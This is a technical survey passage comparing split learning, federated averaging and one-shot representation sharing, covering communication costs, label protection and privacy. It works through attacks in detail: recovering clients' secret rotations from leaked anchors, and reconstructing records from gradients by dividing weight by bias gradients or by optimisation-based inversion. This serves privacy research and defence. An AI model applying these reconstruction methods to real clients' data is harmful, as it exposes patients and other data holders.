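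The next prediction for this picture is about 1.49, the same as after one step on a single machine. The server has not received the pixels or the client's weights. The client has not received the server's weights, but in a network this small the cut-layer gradient it receives is a multiple of them.

In practice, the client sends activations for a whole batch of examples at once. A client with 500 images in batches of 10 makes this exchange 50 times per pass and waits for the server each time. Split learning therefore needs a steadier connection than federated averaging, in which the same client could take all 50 steps, or 250 over five passes, without contacting the server.

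Gupta and Raskar found that the exchange had almost no effect on accuracy. Their split network classified 92.43% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 92.45% for a network trained on one machine, and both reached 57.1% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. To measure what participants gain from cooperating, they also trained a network on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data, as one of ten clients might hold, and it reached only 72.53%.

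### Keeping the labels on the client

In a language model, the label for each token is the next token in the text. For "the patient has diabetes", the inputs are "the patient has" and the labels are "patient has diabetes". A client that sends its labels therefore sends nearly the whole text, no matter how hard it is to recover the text from the activations. Yao and Li keep the labels on the client for this reason.

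The U-shaped variant makes this possible by giving the client the last layers as well as the first. Each step then takes four transmissions instead of two:

- The client sends the activations from its first layers.
- The server runs its middle layers and returns their outputs.
- The client completes the prediction, computes the loss and sends back the gradient with respect to those outputs.
- The server works backwards through its layers and returns the cut-layer gradient for the client's first layers.

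Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that this arrangement doubles the traffic. It also protects the labels only while the server lacks a good copy of the client's last layers. Jin and colleagues point out that a server with such a copy can apply it to its own outputs to predict the labels.

Geng and colleagues remove two of the four transmissions. In many language models, the same table converts tokens into lists of numbers at the start and converts the final numbers back into tokens at the end. Their client looks up the next token in this table and sends its list of numbers as the target, so the server can compute the loss without receiving the token itself. In one experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this cut traffic from 5.86 to 2.88 GB and training time from 865 to 462 minutes, with almost no loss of accuracy.

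The saving weakens the protection of the labels. To show that the lists make good targets, Geng and colleagues converted them back into tokens, recovering the right token 99.5% of the time with the table from a small Llama 3.2 model. A server that has the table can do the same, and Llama's is public. The researchers suggest that clients could scramble the lists with a secret transformation.

### Taking turns, or training in parallel

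In Gupta and Raskar's method, clients take turns and can pass on the client-side weights in two ways. In peer-to-peer mode, the server gives the next client the previous client's address, and the previous client sends the weights directly. In centralised mode, each client uploads an encrypted file of weights to the server or a third party, and the next client downloads and decrypts it.

When clients take turns training, all but one are idle. Taking turns can also make training unstable when clients hold different kinds of data, because each client's training may overwrite what the model learned from the last. Zhang, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Efficiency of Communications in Federated Split Learning*, warn that training may then fail to converge. Clients can instead keep their own first layers throughout. Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2019), in *Detailed comparison of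 communication efficiency of split learning and federated learning*, observe that this reveals less, because clients don't pass weights to each other, but it also loses the synchronisation that passing them provides.

*SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) combines split learning and federated learning. All clients run their first layers at the same time and send the activations to a main server, which finishes the predictions and returns each client's cut-layer gradient. The clients use these gradients to update their layers, then send the layers to a second server, the fed server, which combines them by federated averaging and returns the result for the next round. In version 1, the main server also trains a separate copy of its own layers for each client and averages the copies. In version 2, it keeps a single copy and updates it on each client's activations in turn, in random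 order.

With several clients, both versions of SplitFed trained four to six times faster than sequential split learning. Their accuracy relative to federated averaging varied. On photographs of skin lesions, with ResNet18 and five clients, the two versions reached 79.0% and 79.2%, ahead of federated averaging at 77.5% and close to the 79.3% from training on pooled data. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, LeNet, they reached 62.6% and 63.8%, while federated averaging reached 69.4%. With a larger network, VGG16, on the same images, federated averaging reached about 67%, but neither SplitFed nor sequential split learning converged, and Thapa and colleagues did not establish why. Although sequential split learning matches single-machine training in theory, a split network can still be hard to train.

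### How much each design sends

Let $N$ be the number of parameters in the model, $n$ the number of examples one client holds, $q$ the number of outputs at the cut layer, and $\beta$ the fraction of the parameters on the client. A federated client downloads the model and uploads an update of the same length. A split client sends $q$ activations per example and receives a cut-layer gradient of the same length. It also downloads the client's layers before its turn and uploads them afterwards. The traffic, counted in numbers sent and received, is therefore

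$$T_{\text{federated}} = 2N \ \text{ per round}, \qquad T_{\text{split}} = 2nq + 2\beta N \ \text{ per pass}.$$

The running example has a model of 10 million parameters and a cut layer of 16,384 outputs. Leaving out the client's layers, which add only 0.2 million numbers if they make up 1% of the model, the totals are:

| Images on the client | Federated, one round | Split, one pass |
|---|---|---|
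| 100 | 20 million | 3.3 million |
| 500 | 20 million | 16.4 million |
| 610 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 5,000 | 20 million | 164 million |

The two designs transfer the same amount of data when $n = N/q$, here at about 610 images. Singh and colleagues derived the same crossover for $K$ clients that share $p$ examples equally, as $N = pq/K$. For clients that hand over their layers, Singh and colleagues count one transfer per client instead of two and get $N = 2pq/((2-\beta)K)$, which is almost the same if $\beta$ is small. They conclude that larger models and more clients favour split learning, while more data favours federated learning. More clients favour split learning only if the total amount of data is fixed, so that each client has less of it. A new hospital that brings its own records does not change the comparison for the existing hospitals.

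Vepakomma and colleagues' figures for a ResNet trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 fit the formula. With 100 clients holding 500 images each, split learning needed 6 GB per client and federated learning needed 3 GB. With 500 clients holding 100 images each, split learning needed 1.2 GB per client, a fifth of its earlier figure, and federated learning needed 2.4 GB.

A federated round can include several passes over the client's data, however. A federated client that makes five passes before it reports still transfers 20 million numbers, while a split client with 500 images transfers 82 million over five passes. The break-even point then falls to about 122 images. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which split learning converged much faster, which would reduce its total transfer. The comparison therefore depends on how many passes each design needs for a given task.

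The amount of traffic also depends on where the client cuts the network. Zhang and colleagues note that in the image classifier VGG-16, the first convolutional layer produces twice as many numbers as the second, so a client can halve its traffic by computing one more layer. In a language model, moving the cut from one block to another doesn't reduce traffic, because all the blocks produce lists of the same length. If the model has a width of 4,096, each transmission for a 1,000-token text contains 4.1 million numbers. The U-shaped variant makes four transmissions per pass, for a total of 16.4 million numbers, as many as the 500 images require in the basic version.

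LoRA weakens the case for using split learning with large models. A federated client that uses LoRA sends only the small added matrices, however large the frozen model is, whereas a split client still sends activations for every token. In *SplitLite*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that activations and cut-layer gradients made up most of the traffic in split fine-tuning, and the LoRA matrices a much smaller share. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a sentence-comparison task with six clients generated 437 GiB of traffic in total.

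*SplitLite* reduces this by having the client and server send only a compressed version of the change in activations after the first pass. This works because the activations for a given example change little from one pass to the next. The method brought the total down to 83 GiB without reducing accuracy, and cut the estimated training time at average 5G speeds from 21.1 to 4.5 hours. For large language models, the reason to split is to save memory on the client. Federated LoRA would send less data, but fine-tuning this Llama model with LoRA can take over 16 GB of memory on each client.

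### Why the server cannot work from a sum

Secure aggregation works in federated learning because the server only adds the updates. In split learning, the server has to run the rest of the network on each example, and for most layers the output for a sum of inputs differs from the sum of their separate outputs. Suppose one of the server's units, which replaces negative values with zero, computes 3 for one picture and −3 for another. It outputs 3 and 0. If the server had received only the sum of the two pictures' activations, the unit would have computed 3 − 3 = 0 and output 0. That is wrong for the first picture, and the server could not work out either picture's output from it.

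Adding the activations together would fail even if the server's layers computed only weighted sums. Suppose two pictures both have the label 1, and the current weights give predictions of 2 and 0. Each prediction is off by 1, but the predictions and the labels both add up to 2, so a server that receives only totals would calculate an error of zero. The server also could not return a separate cut-layer gradient for each picture, which the clients need to train their own layers.

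In SplitFed, only the averaging of the client layers is a plain sum, so clients can mask those layers. Thapa and colleagues propose having clients encrypt their layers in a form that allows averaging, so that the main server could also do the fed server's work. Neither measure protects the activations, which still reach the main server one client at a time. Jin and colleagues likewise describe secure aggregation and differential privacy as established defences for the uploaded updates, and treat the exchange at the cut as a separate exposure that only split learning has.

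SplitFed therefore exposes two kinds of message where federated learning exposes one. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a server with both the activations and the updated client layers can reconstruct the input. Thapa and colleagues assume that the main server and the fed server do not collude. This assumption is still needed when the client layers are masked, because every client starts the next round from the same average. A main server that obtains the average has the exact weights that produced the first activations of that round.

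Other protections have to act on the activations. Clients can add noise to them, which reduces accuracy, or encrypt them so that the server computes on them without being able to read them, which takes more computing time. Gupta and Raskar also suggested passing them through a chain of intermediaries that each run a few layers, like relays in the Tor network. This would hide which client sent a record, but the first intermediary would still receive that record's activations.

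### A model that stays split

A federated client can run the finished model on its own device, but if a split model stays split after training, the client has to send the server activations for every new record it wants a prediction about. A clinic that trained on 500 images and then classifies 50 new ones a day will have sent activations for another 500 images after ten days, and these may come from patients who had nothing to do with the training project. With a language model, the client sends activations for each token of the question and for the answer's tokens as they are generated.

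Some systems split the model specifically for this stage. *Unsupervised Head Network Personalization for Split Computing via Federated Learning* (2026) measures the computation and traffic of a ResNet-18 image classifier divided between a device and a server. Its training method reduces total computation by 24% while keeping the device's work about as small as an early cut would. The device still has to contact the server for every prediction.

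The alternative is to join the two parts after training, as *Could Model Partitioning Make Federated Learning More Sustainable?* (2026) describes. Using a model takes much less memory than training it. The weights of the 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB at 2 bytes each, or 3.5 GB at 4 bits each, so a phone that cannot train the model may be able to run it. But the server's owner then has to hand over the server's layers, which defeats the purpose if the aim was to keep them secret. Gupta and Raskar proposed a compromise in which both parties run public data through the split network and use its outputs to train a separate, complete network that anyone can use.

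### Fine-tuning language models on small devices

Split learning can now use ordinary phones to help train models that are far too large for them. Geng and colleagues connected three phones with 8 GB of memory and two developer boards with 4 GB to a server over wi-fi. They fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, with each client holding the first two blocks. In the U-shaped arrangement, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 58.1% to 72.7% after about 14 hours of training.

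Clients don't all need to hold the same number of layers. *Memory-Efficient Split Federated Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning on Heterogeneous Mobile Devices* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each phone as many layers as it can manage. The server keeps one full model and trains the LoRA matrices for one phone after another, in an order chosen to save time. The method reduced memory use by 79% and training time by 6% compared with other methods.

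Geng and colleagues also tested a version for devices with unreliable connections. Each client runs its data through its layers once, uploads the activations and the targets, and goes offline. The server then trains its own layers on the stored activations for any number of passes. This requires only one upload per client, but the client's layers stay fixed.

All of this assumes that the server's layers improve the result, which is not always true. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, reviewed six comparisons between split language models and models trained from scratch on the client alone. The client-only model did better in all six, so the clients had exposed their activations for no benefit. Politis and Pappas also explain that a fair test has to train the client-only model separately. A common shortcut is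 to switch off the server's contribution in a finished split model, but the model then performs badly only because the client's layers have learned to rely on that contribution.

In a later set of seven configurations in the same review, the server's contribution passed the required minimum every time, so the result depends on the model and the task. A server is most likely to help when its layers come from a large pre-trained model that the client could not run. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, a model with half a billion parameters reached 45.6% on MMLU after fine-tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B reached 72.7%. But Qwen3-4B, with half as many parameters as the Llama model, reached 74.5%. As smaller models improve, more clients will be able to match a split model with one that runs entirely on their own hardware, without sending activations.

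## The case for uploading representations once

In representation sharing, a client uploads once and then waits for the finished model. The client with 500 images sends 500 × 768 = 384,000 numbers, compared with 20 million in one federated round and 16.4 million in one pass of split learning. The upload grows with the number of records, but the client would need about 26,000 images to send as much as in one federated round.

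### One upload in place of many rounds

Some hospitals keep confidential records on servers disconnected from outside networks. Sugawara, Kawamata and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Round Clustered Federated Learning via Data Collaboration Analysis for Non-IID Data*, argue that repeated communication rounds suit these hospitals poorly, because every exchange takes effort and adds a security risk. Staff could carry a single upload out on a disk.

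The server, usually called the analyst in papers on this method, ends up with an ordinary table of numbers. It can train any kind of model on the table and try different settings without contacting the clients again. Imakura, Bogdanova and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy and Privacy Evaluations of Collaborative Data Analysis*, add that the clients can hand the analysis to an outside firm or a data-analysis competition. The paper also lists protection from poisoned model updates as an advantage, though a dishonest client can still upload false records.

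Sharing representations can improve accuracy substantially when each client has little data. Imakura and colleagues gave ten clients 100 handwritten digits each and had them upload 25 numbers per image. The shared model classified 92.8% of test digits correctly, compared with 93.6% for a model trained on the pooled originals and 75.5% for models that each client trained alone.

Sharing representations works less well when clients hold different kinds of records. Sugawara and colleagues divided a dataset on forest types among 100 clients so that each held only three of the seven types. Plain representation sharing reached 76.1% accuracy, no better than each client training alone. With only two types per client, it reached 77.5%, against 89.6% for training alone. To address this, they had the server compare the clients' label counts, group clients with a similar mix, and train one model per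 group, which needs no further communication. This raised accuracy to 83.9% with three types and 93.8% with two. A federated method that also groups clients needed 15 to 24 rounds to match these results and transferred 0.70 to 1.12 MB per client, against 0.27 MB for the single upload. The grouping requires the server to see every record's label, which in a medical project may be the diagnosis.

### What the encoder does

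The simplest encoder is a frozen pretrained network, which the client downloads and runs but never trains. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a data holder computes the encodings, often called embeddings, and recipients train small models on them. Institutions have released embeddings of chest X-rays this way. The encoder is public, so an attacker can run it too.

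Encoding a record discards some detail but does not make it anonymous, though supporters often treat the encoding itself as protection. *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025), a study of automatic diagnosis coding, calls embeddings "non-invertible, lossy representations" and so a second layer of privacy. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, 2026) tested five frozen encoders against an attacker who has the released embeddings, the public encoder and other scans of the patients. The attacker only needs to find which embedding belongs to whom, not rebuild a scan. For the riskiest encoder, the best match was the right patient up to 99% of the time in one dataset and over 90% in another, although nobody had trained the encoders to identify people. The embeddings also revealed the patient's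 recorded sex, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the two sexes) of 90.9% and 95.5%.

A data holder can try to remove such traits before release. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a transformation that the holder fits once on its own labelled data and then applies to every embedding. The holder can also train the encoder to discard private detail. *Power Mechanism* (Vepakomma and Ponkshe, 2025) does this with a penalty for privacy loss, and the server can then use neural networks, random forests or other standard methods.

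Another option is for clients to upload summary statistics instead of individual records. *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (Turazza, Picone and Mamei, 2026) assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and *HE-OFT* (2026) describes the single upload from each client in that method as summary statistics for each class. Counts, sums and sums of products are enough to fit a Gaussian. They can be added across clients, so secure aggregation could hide each client's share. The server then has no individual records on which to train an arbitrary model.

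The remaining approach keeps the transformation secret. Geometric perturbation applies one secret rotation and then one secret shift to all of a client's records. The distances between records stay the same, and many methods depend only on those distances. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (Giannella, Liu and Kargupta, 2009) notes that some clustering algorithms produce exactly the same groups from the transformed data as from the original data.

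They also showed that an outsider who has a few of the original records can estimate others. The attacker works out which uploaded rows correspond to the known records, then picks at random one of the transformations that fit these pairs and applies it in reverse. In a dataset with 16 numbers per record, four known records were enough to estimate an unknown one to within 7%, with a probability above 0.8. Each patient knows their own record, so four patients could mount this attack by pooling theirs. An attacker with no original records but a moderately large sample from the same population can instead match the directions in which the sample varies most to those in the upload.

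### Aligning two secret rotations

If all clients use the same secret transformation, any client can undo it on everyone's uploads, but if each client picks its own, the uploads are incompatible. In *On Lightweight Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning for Internet of Things* (2020), the server trains a neural network on the mixture of incompatible uploads, even though this makes the data much harder to learn from. Data Collaboration analysis, which Imakura and Sakurai proposed in 2019, uses anchor records to make the uploads compatible.

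Suppose two hospitals each hold the two-pixel picture with brightness 3 and 1. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ sends a point $(a, b)$ to

$$(a\cos\theta - b\sin\theta,\; a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta).$$

Hospital A secretly chooses a rotation of 90°, and Hospital B secretly chooses one of about 53.1°, whose cosine is 0.6 and sine is 0.8. They agree on two dummy anchor records, which they do not show to the server. Each hospital then applies its own rotation to the anchors and the picture.

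| | Original | Hospital A uploads | Hospital B uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First anchor | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Second anchor | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Picture | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) |

The server knows that the anchor rows describe the same records, so it looks for the rotation that carries B's anchors onto A's. The answer is a further 36.9°, with cosine 0.8 and sine 0.6. It sends (−1, 2) to (−2, 1) and (2, 1) to (1, 2). Applied to B's picture, it gives

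$$(0.8 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 3,\; 0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3) = (-1, 3),$$

which is exactly what A uploaded. The server can now pool the two hospitals' records. It has learned the difference between the two secret angles but neither angle. As far as it can tell, (−1, 3) could be the picture (3, 1) turned by 90° or the picture (1, 3) turned by 36.9°.

A rotation alone leaves a completely black picture at (0, 0), so the secret shift hides its position. The server removes each hospital's shift by subtracting the average of that hospital's uploaded anchors, then looks for the rotation.

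With more than two numbers per record, the rotation becomes a matrix. In *Data Collaboration Analysis with Orthonormal Basis Selection and Alignment*, Nosaka, Suetake and colleagues (2024) have each client compress its records to their main directions of variation and then apply a random rotation. The server can then find the aligning matrices with a direct formula for the orthogonal Procrustes problem, up to 100 times faster than earlier alignment methods. The server then sends each client its matrix and the trained model. The client encodes, aligns and classifies new records on its own machine, so unlike a client in split learning, it uploads nothing to get a prediction.

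The 2024 paper restates a theorem that a server that follows the protocol cannot infer a client's records if it does not know the anchors. The anchors may come from a public database, but the server must not learn which records the clients chose. *Interpretable collaborative data analysis on distributed data* (2020) states a second condition, that the server does not collude with any client.

### What one disclosure opens

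Every client has the anchors, so any of them can break this condition. Suppose hospital A gives the two anchors to the server. The first anchor was (1, 2), and hospital B uploaded it as (−1, 2), so the server can work out that B turned it by 53.1°. The server then turns B's picture back by the same angle and gets (3, 1), even though B followed every rule and never shared its angle.

In 2021, the method's developers, Imakura and colleagues, proved that if the server and a client collude, only the compression protects the records. Compression helps because reducing a 784-pixel image to 25 numbers discards some detail. The researchers measured this protection as the error that remains when an attacker reverses the encoding. For the worst-protected image, the error was less than 0.001% of the image's size. Removing every image with an error below 10% left each client with about 77 of its 100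 images and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 91.7%. Requiring an error of at least 50% left 16 images per client and lowered accuracy to 81.4%. These thresholds limit how accurately one reconstruction method can recover an image, but they don't provide differential privacy.

Nosaka, Suetake and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Data Perturbation with Noisy-Anchor Alignment for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning*, worked out when the recovery is exact. Let $X_i$ be client $i$'s records, one per row, and $A$ the anchors. The client has a secret rotation matrix $O_i$ (which may also include a reflection) and a secret shift $\psi_i$, and uploads

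$$Y_i = X_i O_i + \mathbf{1}\psi_i^\top, \qquad B_i = A\,O_i + \mathbf{1}\psi_i^\top.$$

Subtracting the average row from the anchors and from their uploaded version removes the shift and leaves $\bar B_i = \bar A\,O_i$. An attacker who knows $A$ can solve this for the rotation, obtain the shift from the averages, and undo both:

$$O_i = \bar A^{+}\bar B_i, \qquad X_i = (Y_i - \mathbf{1}\psi_i^\top)\,O_i^\top,$$

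where $\bar A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\bar A$. The solution is exact if $\bar A$ has full column rank, meaning that the anchors vary in every direction in which the records can vary. For records of $d$ numbers this takes at least $d + 1$ anchors. The proof that the server can align the uploads exactly uses the same condition, so clients cannot simply choose poorer anchors without putting the alignment at risk.

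Under this condition, the aligned uploads are identical to what the clients would have sent if they had all used one client's transformation. Nosaka and colleagues conclude that the separate secrets add no protection once a client colludes. If clients add noise to their records before uploading them, the attacker still recovers every rotation exactly, so only the noise protects the original records.

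### Noise on the anchors

The remedy in the 2026 paper is to add random noise to the uploaded anchors but not to the uploaded records. In the small example, hospital B might upload its first anchor as (−0.8, 2.3) instead of (−1, 2). A server that knows the true anchor would then estimate B's angle as about 46° instead of 53° and reconstruct the picture as roughly (2.8, 1.4). The noise also makes the honest server's alignment less accurate, but the distances among B's own records stay exact. The method is useful if the misalignment reduces a classifier's accuracy less than it reduces the accuracy of the attacker's reconstruction.

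Nosaka and colleagues tested this on CelebA and VGGFace2, two collections of face photographs. Ten clients each held photographs of 100 people. A public, fixed compression reduced each image from 12,288 numbers to 400, and each client then applied its own secret rotation and shift. The server trained a network to tell whether a person was smiling and tested it on people who were not in the training data. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

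To measure leakage, the researchers had the server collude with one client to reconstruct another client's faces. A face-recognition network then compared each reconstruction with different photographs of ten people, including the right person, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. With no noise, the attack recovered the 400 numbers exactly, and the network picked the right person in 55.7% of trials on CelebA and 60.2% on VGGFace2. The rotation no longer gave any protection, so the remaining errors reflect the compression and the limits of the recognition network.

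The researchers then varied the noise and compared smile-detection accuracy at similar levels of leakage, averaging 20 noise draws for each entry:

| Faces matched by the attacker | CelebA, noise on anchors | CelebA, noise on records | VGGFace2, noise on anchors | VGGFace2, noise on records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 71.2% | 63.8% | 73.7% | 68.6% |
| 15% to 25% | 79.2% | 70.6% | 78.1% | 76.3% |
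| 45% or more | 83.8% | 83.5% | 80.1% | 80.5% |

Adding noise to the anchors is clearly better when leakage has to be low, but makes little difference otherwise. The noise required is large, with a standard deviation of up to 0.08 in an experiment where a typical anchor entry was about 0.025.

When the ten clients used separate rotations and uploaded no anchors, accuracy was 69.1% on CelebA and 72.9% on VGGFace2. Noisy anchors at the lowest leakage improved on this by only about two points on one dataset and less than one on the other. Clients that trained alone reached 61.9% on CelebA and 71.9% on VGGFace2, so on VGGFace2 they had little reason to share anything at that level of protection.

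Alignment matters more in larger groups. With 50 clients, accuracy without anchors fell to 61.2% and 67.7%, while noisy anchors at the lowest leakage kept it at 70.3% and 73.2%. At leakage of 45% or more, accuracy rose to 88.2% and 82.2%, close to the results without noise.

These leakage figures are a minimum, because Nosaka and colleagues tried only three ways of estimating the rotation. They used the one that worked best on average, but a better one may exist. They also point out that anchor noise gives no differential privacy for individual records, because the uploaded records keep their exact distances from one another. Someone who already knows a few of a client's records could still try Giannella and colleagues' attack, which does not use the anchors.

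### A copy that stays with the server

In split learning, the server sends cut-layer gradients back to the client, and a malicious server can send false ones to make the encoder reveal more. Uploading representations once prevents this attack because the client receives no gradients. But without gradients the encoder also cannot adapt to the task, and the model cannot use any information the encoder discards.

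The more serious difference is how long the server keeps the data. A federated server can discard each update after using it, and a split server can discard the activations after each step. In representation sharing, the server trains on a stored table and must keep it to try new models later. An attacker who obtains the table can also keep trying new attacks on it. If any of 50 hospitals leaks its copy of the anchors ten years from now, anyone with the server's files can open the noiseless uploads of all the others. In Nosaka and colleagues' 2024 paper, clients can generate the anchors from a shared random seed, so the secret may be very small. A client can choose a new rotation for its next project, but it cannot change the one that protects records it has already uploaded.

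Better attacks can expose the data in old uploads even if nothing else is disclosed. InstaHide, which blends several private images into each shared one, seemed to allow central training on disguised data. *Augmented Mixup Procedure for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Training* (Pleșa, Clérot and colleagues) explains that such blending produces systems of linear equations that an attacker can exploit to reconstruct the images. If a neural network produced the encodings, attackers can train a second network to reverse them.

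Data-protection law may also treat the stored table as personal data. In *Non-readily identifiable data collaboration analysis for multiple datasets including personal information*, written with the Japanese company NTT DATA, Imakura, Sakurai and colleagues (2022) point out that European, Californian and Japanese law all cover data that identifies people indirectly. A hospital has to keep its encoder to make predictions, so it can encode its patients' records again and find the matching rows in the server's table, even if it shuffled the rows before uploading. By the paper's definition, that makes the uploads readily identifiable. The authors propose shuffling the rows and using encoders that the hospital can delete afterwards and nobody can rebuild. On a hospital dataset, this version still improved recognition by nine percentage points over local training. Deleting the encoder alone would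 not have protected hospital B, because the server worked out B's rotation from the anchors it had kept.

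## How much of the data can be recovered from model updates

A federated client's model update mixes all of its records together, unlike a table of representations, so an attacker has to separate the records as well as decode them. Researchers call this attack gradient inversion, and they disagree about how often it works. "Gradient" here means the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The attacks below start from one client's update, with no noise added and no secure aggregation to hide it in a sum.

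### Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient

The two-pixel network's update revealed the ratio of the two pixel values. Most real layers also have biases, which are constants that each unit (or neuron) adds to its weighted sum, and an observer can use the slopes for these to calculate the values themselves.

A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ for a record $x$. Like the units of the two-pixel network, it turns a negative result into zero, a rule known as ReLU. Let $c$ be the neuron's sensitivity, meaning how fast the loss rises as $z$ rises. If the record activates the neuron, so that $z$ is positive, the chain rule gives

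$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c.$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels the sensitivity $c$ and leaves the record $x$. If the record is (2, 5) and the sensitivity is 0.3, the client sends a weight gradient of (0.6, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.3. The server computes 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 1.5/0.3 = 5, recovering the record exactly without knowing the label or anything about the later layers.

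With a batch of records, each neuron's gradients are sums over all the records that activate it. If a second record, (4, 1), activates the same neuron with a sensitivity of 0.1, it adds (0.4, 0.1) to the weight gradient and 0.1 to the bias gradient. The server receives (1.0, 1.6) and 0.4, and the division gives (2.5, 4), a blend of three parts of the first record to one part of the second. Sensitivities can be negative, and if the second record's were −0.2, the division would give (−2, 13), which may not be a possible record.

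Exact recovery needs a neuron that only one record activates. Each neuron has a flat boundary through the space of possible records and activates only for records on one side. A record at the edge of the batch can be alone on that side, but a record surrounded by others cannot. In an earlier attack that relied on such neurons, a malicious server used 1,000 neurons to recover roughly half of a batch of 100 records.

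### Subtracting each recovered record

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi overcame this limit by removing each record from the update once they had recovered it. Suppose another neuron responds only to the first record, so the server learns (2, 5). The server can run this record through its copy of the model and compute what the record added to every other neuron's update. For the blurred neuron, the record added (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3. Subtracting these from (1.0, 1.6) and 0.4 leaves (0.4, 0.1) and 0.1, and dividing (0.4, 0.1) by 0.1 gives the second record, (4, 1). Each removal can leave another neuron with only one record, so the process can continue through the batch.

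To compute a record's contribution, the server also needs its label. It tries every possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the bias gradient it received. If no label does, the result is a blend, such as (2.5, 4). The server can therefore tell which results are real records without having seen the originals.

The researchers tested this with an honest-but-curious server and a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The network had its random starting weights, and the client sent the gradient from one training step. The server recovered the following shares of each batch:

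| Data | 64 records | 128 records | 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 small photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 small photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| HARUS phone-sensor records | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |

The paper's headline range of 94 to 100% for batches of up to 128 fits ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but not the other datasets.

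These averages also don't show whose data is most exposed. In one batch of 256 images, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes, for a total of 61, and then stalled. It recovered unusual images first, often ones darker than the rest, because the neurons that seldom fire respond to unusual inputs. If the same is true of medical records, the patients who differ most from the others lose their privacy first.

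A malicious server can recover more data by adjusting the first-layer biases, which control how many records activate each neuron. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered complete batches of 512 HARUS records by using a separate batch of similar data to choose the biases. Without such data, they still recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet photographs.

All of this depends on the client taking a single step and on a fully connected first layer, in which every neuron receives every input value, followed by ReLU. In federated averaging, a client takes many steps, and each one changes the weights that determine which neurons respond. The researchers leave multiple steps, and networks that begin with a convolutional layer, to future work. Their calculations used 64-bit numbers, and less precise numbers from a client would introduce rounding errors that could build up with each subtraction.

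### Searching for an input that fits the update

The better-known attacks do not need a special first layer. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace them to work by Zhu and colleagues in 2019. The attacker starts with a picture of random noise and computes the gradient it would produce on the shared model. The attacker then compares this with the client's gradient and adjusts the pixels to reduce the mismatch, repeating the process thousands of times. In the notation of Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, the attacker looks for

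$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert \nabla_w L(w, x') - g \rVert^2,$$

where $w$ is the model's weights and $g$ is the gradient the client sent.

Zhu and colleagues' published code attacked LeNet, a small early image classifier. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues obtained much better pictures from larger networks with two changes. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, ignoring their lengths, and they added a penalty $R(x')$ for differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth pictures over noise:

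$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \left[ 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(w,x'),\, g \rangle}{\lVert \nabla_w L(w,x') \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert} \right] + \lambda R(x').$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Valadi and colleagues observe that the core of the method has hardly changed since 2019 and that later attacks have improved mostly by giving the attacker easier conditions or extra information.

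Larger batches give the attacker more values to recover. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a batch of 64 has 9.6 million. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of values per image. Their proof assumes that the mismatch has a single, well-shaped minimum, which is not generally true of neural networks, but their experiments showed the same trend. The model mattered even more than the batch size, as the attack did worse on one image with ResNet-50, a deeper network, than on 64 images with ResNet-18.

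An attacker can read a single record's label from the signs in the last layer's gradient. In a small batch, the attacker can usually work out the labels if no two records share one, so both groups of researchers gave the attacker the labels. Even when the attacker has the labels, images are harder to reconstruct if labels repeat, because images of the same class produce similar gradients. With four CIFAR-10 images, Guo and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.74 between originals and reconstructions when all the labels differed and 0.41 when all were the same, on a scale where 1 means identical. Gradients also become more alike as a model learns, so this attack recovers less from a trained model than from an untrained one.

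Guo and colleagues tested clients that made one, two or five passes over their data before sending their change in weights. If the server treated this change as a single gradient, the similarity between the reconstructed and original images was only 0.13 to 0.23. If it knew the client's training settings and simulated the local steps, the similarity rose to between 0.30 and 0.53. The researchers conclude that federated averaging itself resists the attack, but the server usually chooses those settings, so the higher range is more relevant. In that range, five passes protected the images no better than one.

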